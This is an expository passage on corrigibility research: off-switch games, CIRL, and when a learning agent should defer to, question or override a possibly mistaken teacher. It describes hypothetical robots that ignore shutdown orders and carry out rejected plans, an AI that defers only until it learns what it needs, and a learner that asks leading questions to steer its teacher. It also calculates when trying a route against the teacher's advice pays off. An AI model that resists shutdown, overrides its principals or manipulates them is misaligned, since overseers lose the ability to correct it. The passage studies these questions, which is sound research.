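Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a milder version of this problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

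Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person tells good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss from being overruled for no reason. If the teacher refuses regardless of U, π′ is 0 and the first term disappears.

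More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but adding more than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. In simulations, usefulness fell more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

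Even when the person is rational, an assistant can sometimes do better by acting without permission if each side knows something the other does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has file-deletion code written for either the old or the new version of the person's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, only the person knows which version is installed, and all four combinations are equally likely. Old code earns 3 points on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code earns −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4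 = 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant does no worse by always deferring to a rational person who knows everything it knows. A learner that has found 20 points at position 7 could therefore report the discovery and let its teacher decide. This works only if the teacher reconsiders when told, and the corridor teacher does not.

### When the learner's own model is wrong

Machines can also have misconceptions. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, note that in some cases people should not accept a machine's refusal because the machine is at fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, uses the possibility of machine error to object to the off-switch argument. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In CIRL, a robot tries to maximise a person's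 reward while learning what that reward is.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between an action worth 2 − 52θ and one that is always worth 1. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the person knows which. When θ is 1, the first action is a disaster worth −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the robot takes the first action whatever the person orders. The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time and takes 2.5 points off the average result, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases.

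Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that shutting down would forfeit a good outcome. It is uncertain about θ, as recommended in the off-switch argument, but certain of the formula that contains the error. If the designer makes the robot obey shutdown orders automatically, the person can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A working robot then earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The gain disappears if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the switch.

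A wrong starting probability causes similar trouble. Suppose a designer sets the chance of a misconception at 70 per cent when it is really 5 per cent, and the learner cannot see the task reward. The learner takes the right-hand corridor from the start. It expects its teacher to object in either corridor, so the objection does not change its beliefs. Together, 1,000 such learners, each with its own teacher, gain 600 points per episode and lose 17,100 by doing this.

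Even with a sound model, a robot may no longer have a reason to defer once it has learned what it needs. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. This AI has a reason to keep people in charge only until they tell it the colour.

Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that still works when the rest of the program is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it. The Alignment Forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that deference depends on delicate assumptions, but questions whether people want strict deference. In its examples, robots that don't shut down on command usually pause or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person rejected. Carey's faulty robot, however, does carry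 out the rejected plan.

### Between obeying and overriding

A learner that suspects its teacher can also pause, ask, keep obeying while it records its disagreement, or try the other route once.

Pausing can lose a lot of reward. If there is no penalty for standing still, the corridor learner earns nothing by pausing permanently. When 5 per cent of teachers are wrong, obeying earns an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 18 = 17.25 points. Overriding the teacher would earn 0.75, which is still slightly better than a permanent pause. A pause makes sense when a wrong move would do lasting harm or when better information is on its way.

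Hornig and Mirsky show that a follower can pause forever if it earns a point each time it blocks a harmful order and nothing for reaching the goal. It can keep blocking orders in a "safety trap", a group of states from which no safe action leads to the goal. They prove that the leader and follower will reach the goal if it is reachable and both play well. But the proof assumes that the leader recognises the actions that reach the goal, which a teacher with a distractor goal does not. Hornig and Mirsky have not yet tested the theory in experiments.

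Asking takes up the teacher's time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks permission before picking up each mug. If the learner objects, the teacher also has to notice the objection. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that when language models disagree with a user's false claim, they tend to phrase the disagreement indirectly and mix in agreement. In its study of 300 people, these ambiguous replies could fail to correct the false belief.

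Asking can also go wrong if the learner can influence the answer. Suppose it will adopt whichever goal the teacher names. A neutral question gets the answer "position 0", which lets the learner earn 3 points. A leading question loses the learner 1 point and gets the answer "position 7", which lets it earn 14. A learner that maximises its eventual reward asks the leading question, even though the neutral one would be a point better under either goal. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes this kind of failure and proposes a condition that rules it out. The learner's choice of actions must not change the expected probability of each goal. If it does, the teacher's agreement is not evidence of a misconception.

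A learner can avoid influencing the teacher by obeying while keeping a record. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders. For each one, it checked whether it would have chosen the ordered action itself if it had seen only that order. If it would often have chosen differently, this suggested that its model was missing features, and it kept obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

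Ten obedient episodes in the original corridor would earn 120 fewer points than going right. The record would also show no disagreement, since every order is consistent with a prize at position 0. Carey describes a worse failure, in which the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The person always orders the good one, so the robot appears to predict every order perfectly, but after the trial period it takes the bad one every time. A record of results is more useful, because a single obedient trip distinguishes the two corridors if the learner can see the task reward.

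If the learner can see the prize only at position 7, it has to go there against the teacher's advice. Suppose it has N episodes left and walks right in the first. If the teacher is wrong, it gains 12 points in all N episodes. If the teacher is right, it loses 18 points once and then goes back to obeying. The test pays on average if

0.05 × 12N > 0.95 × 18, which gives N > 28.5

A learner with no evidence against its teacher should therefore still try the other end once if it has at least 29 episodes left. This number matches the evidence threshold because repeating a gain 28.5 times raises the average as much as making a misconception 28.5 times more likely relative to a correct teacher.

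This works only if the learner can go back. In *RoboThink* (2026), for example, a robot that has started the wrong task tries to go back by running its past commands in reverse, with its gripper open, before it follows the corrected instruction. This can return the arm to its starting position, but it can't undo effects such as spilled coffee.

Suppose a learner that walks right against a correct teacher gets stuck there and earns nothing in later episodes. The loss is then 18N instead of 18, so N cancels from both sides of the comparison. At a 5 per cent chance of a misconception, the test is never worthwhile, however long the learner has left. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call an extreme version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever,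 and the learner cannot tell which is which until it has chosen.

Plaut and colleagues have the learner ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations and reuse the answers in similar ones. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the learner's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero, as does the rate at which it asks. But if the corridor teacher were the mentor, a learner that earned 3 points per episode forever would have no shortfall. Plaut and colleagues also mention earlier work by Kosoy in which a learner can eventually do as well as possible with an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The careless teacher could meet these conditions because it usually points right, but the corridor teacher could not because it never does.
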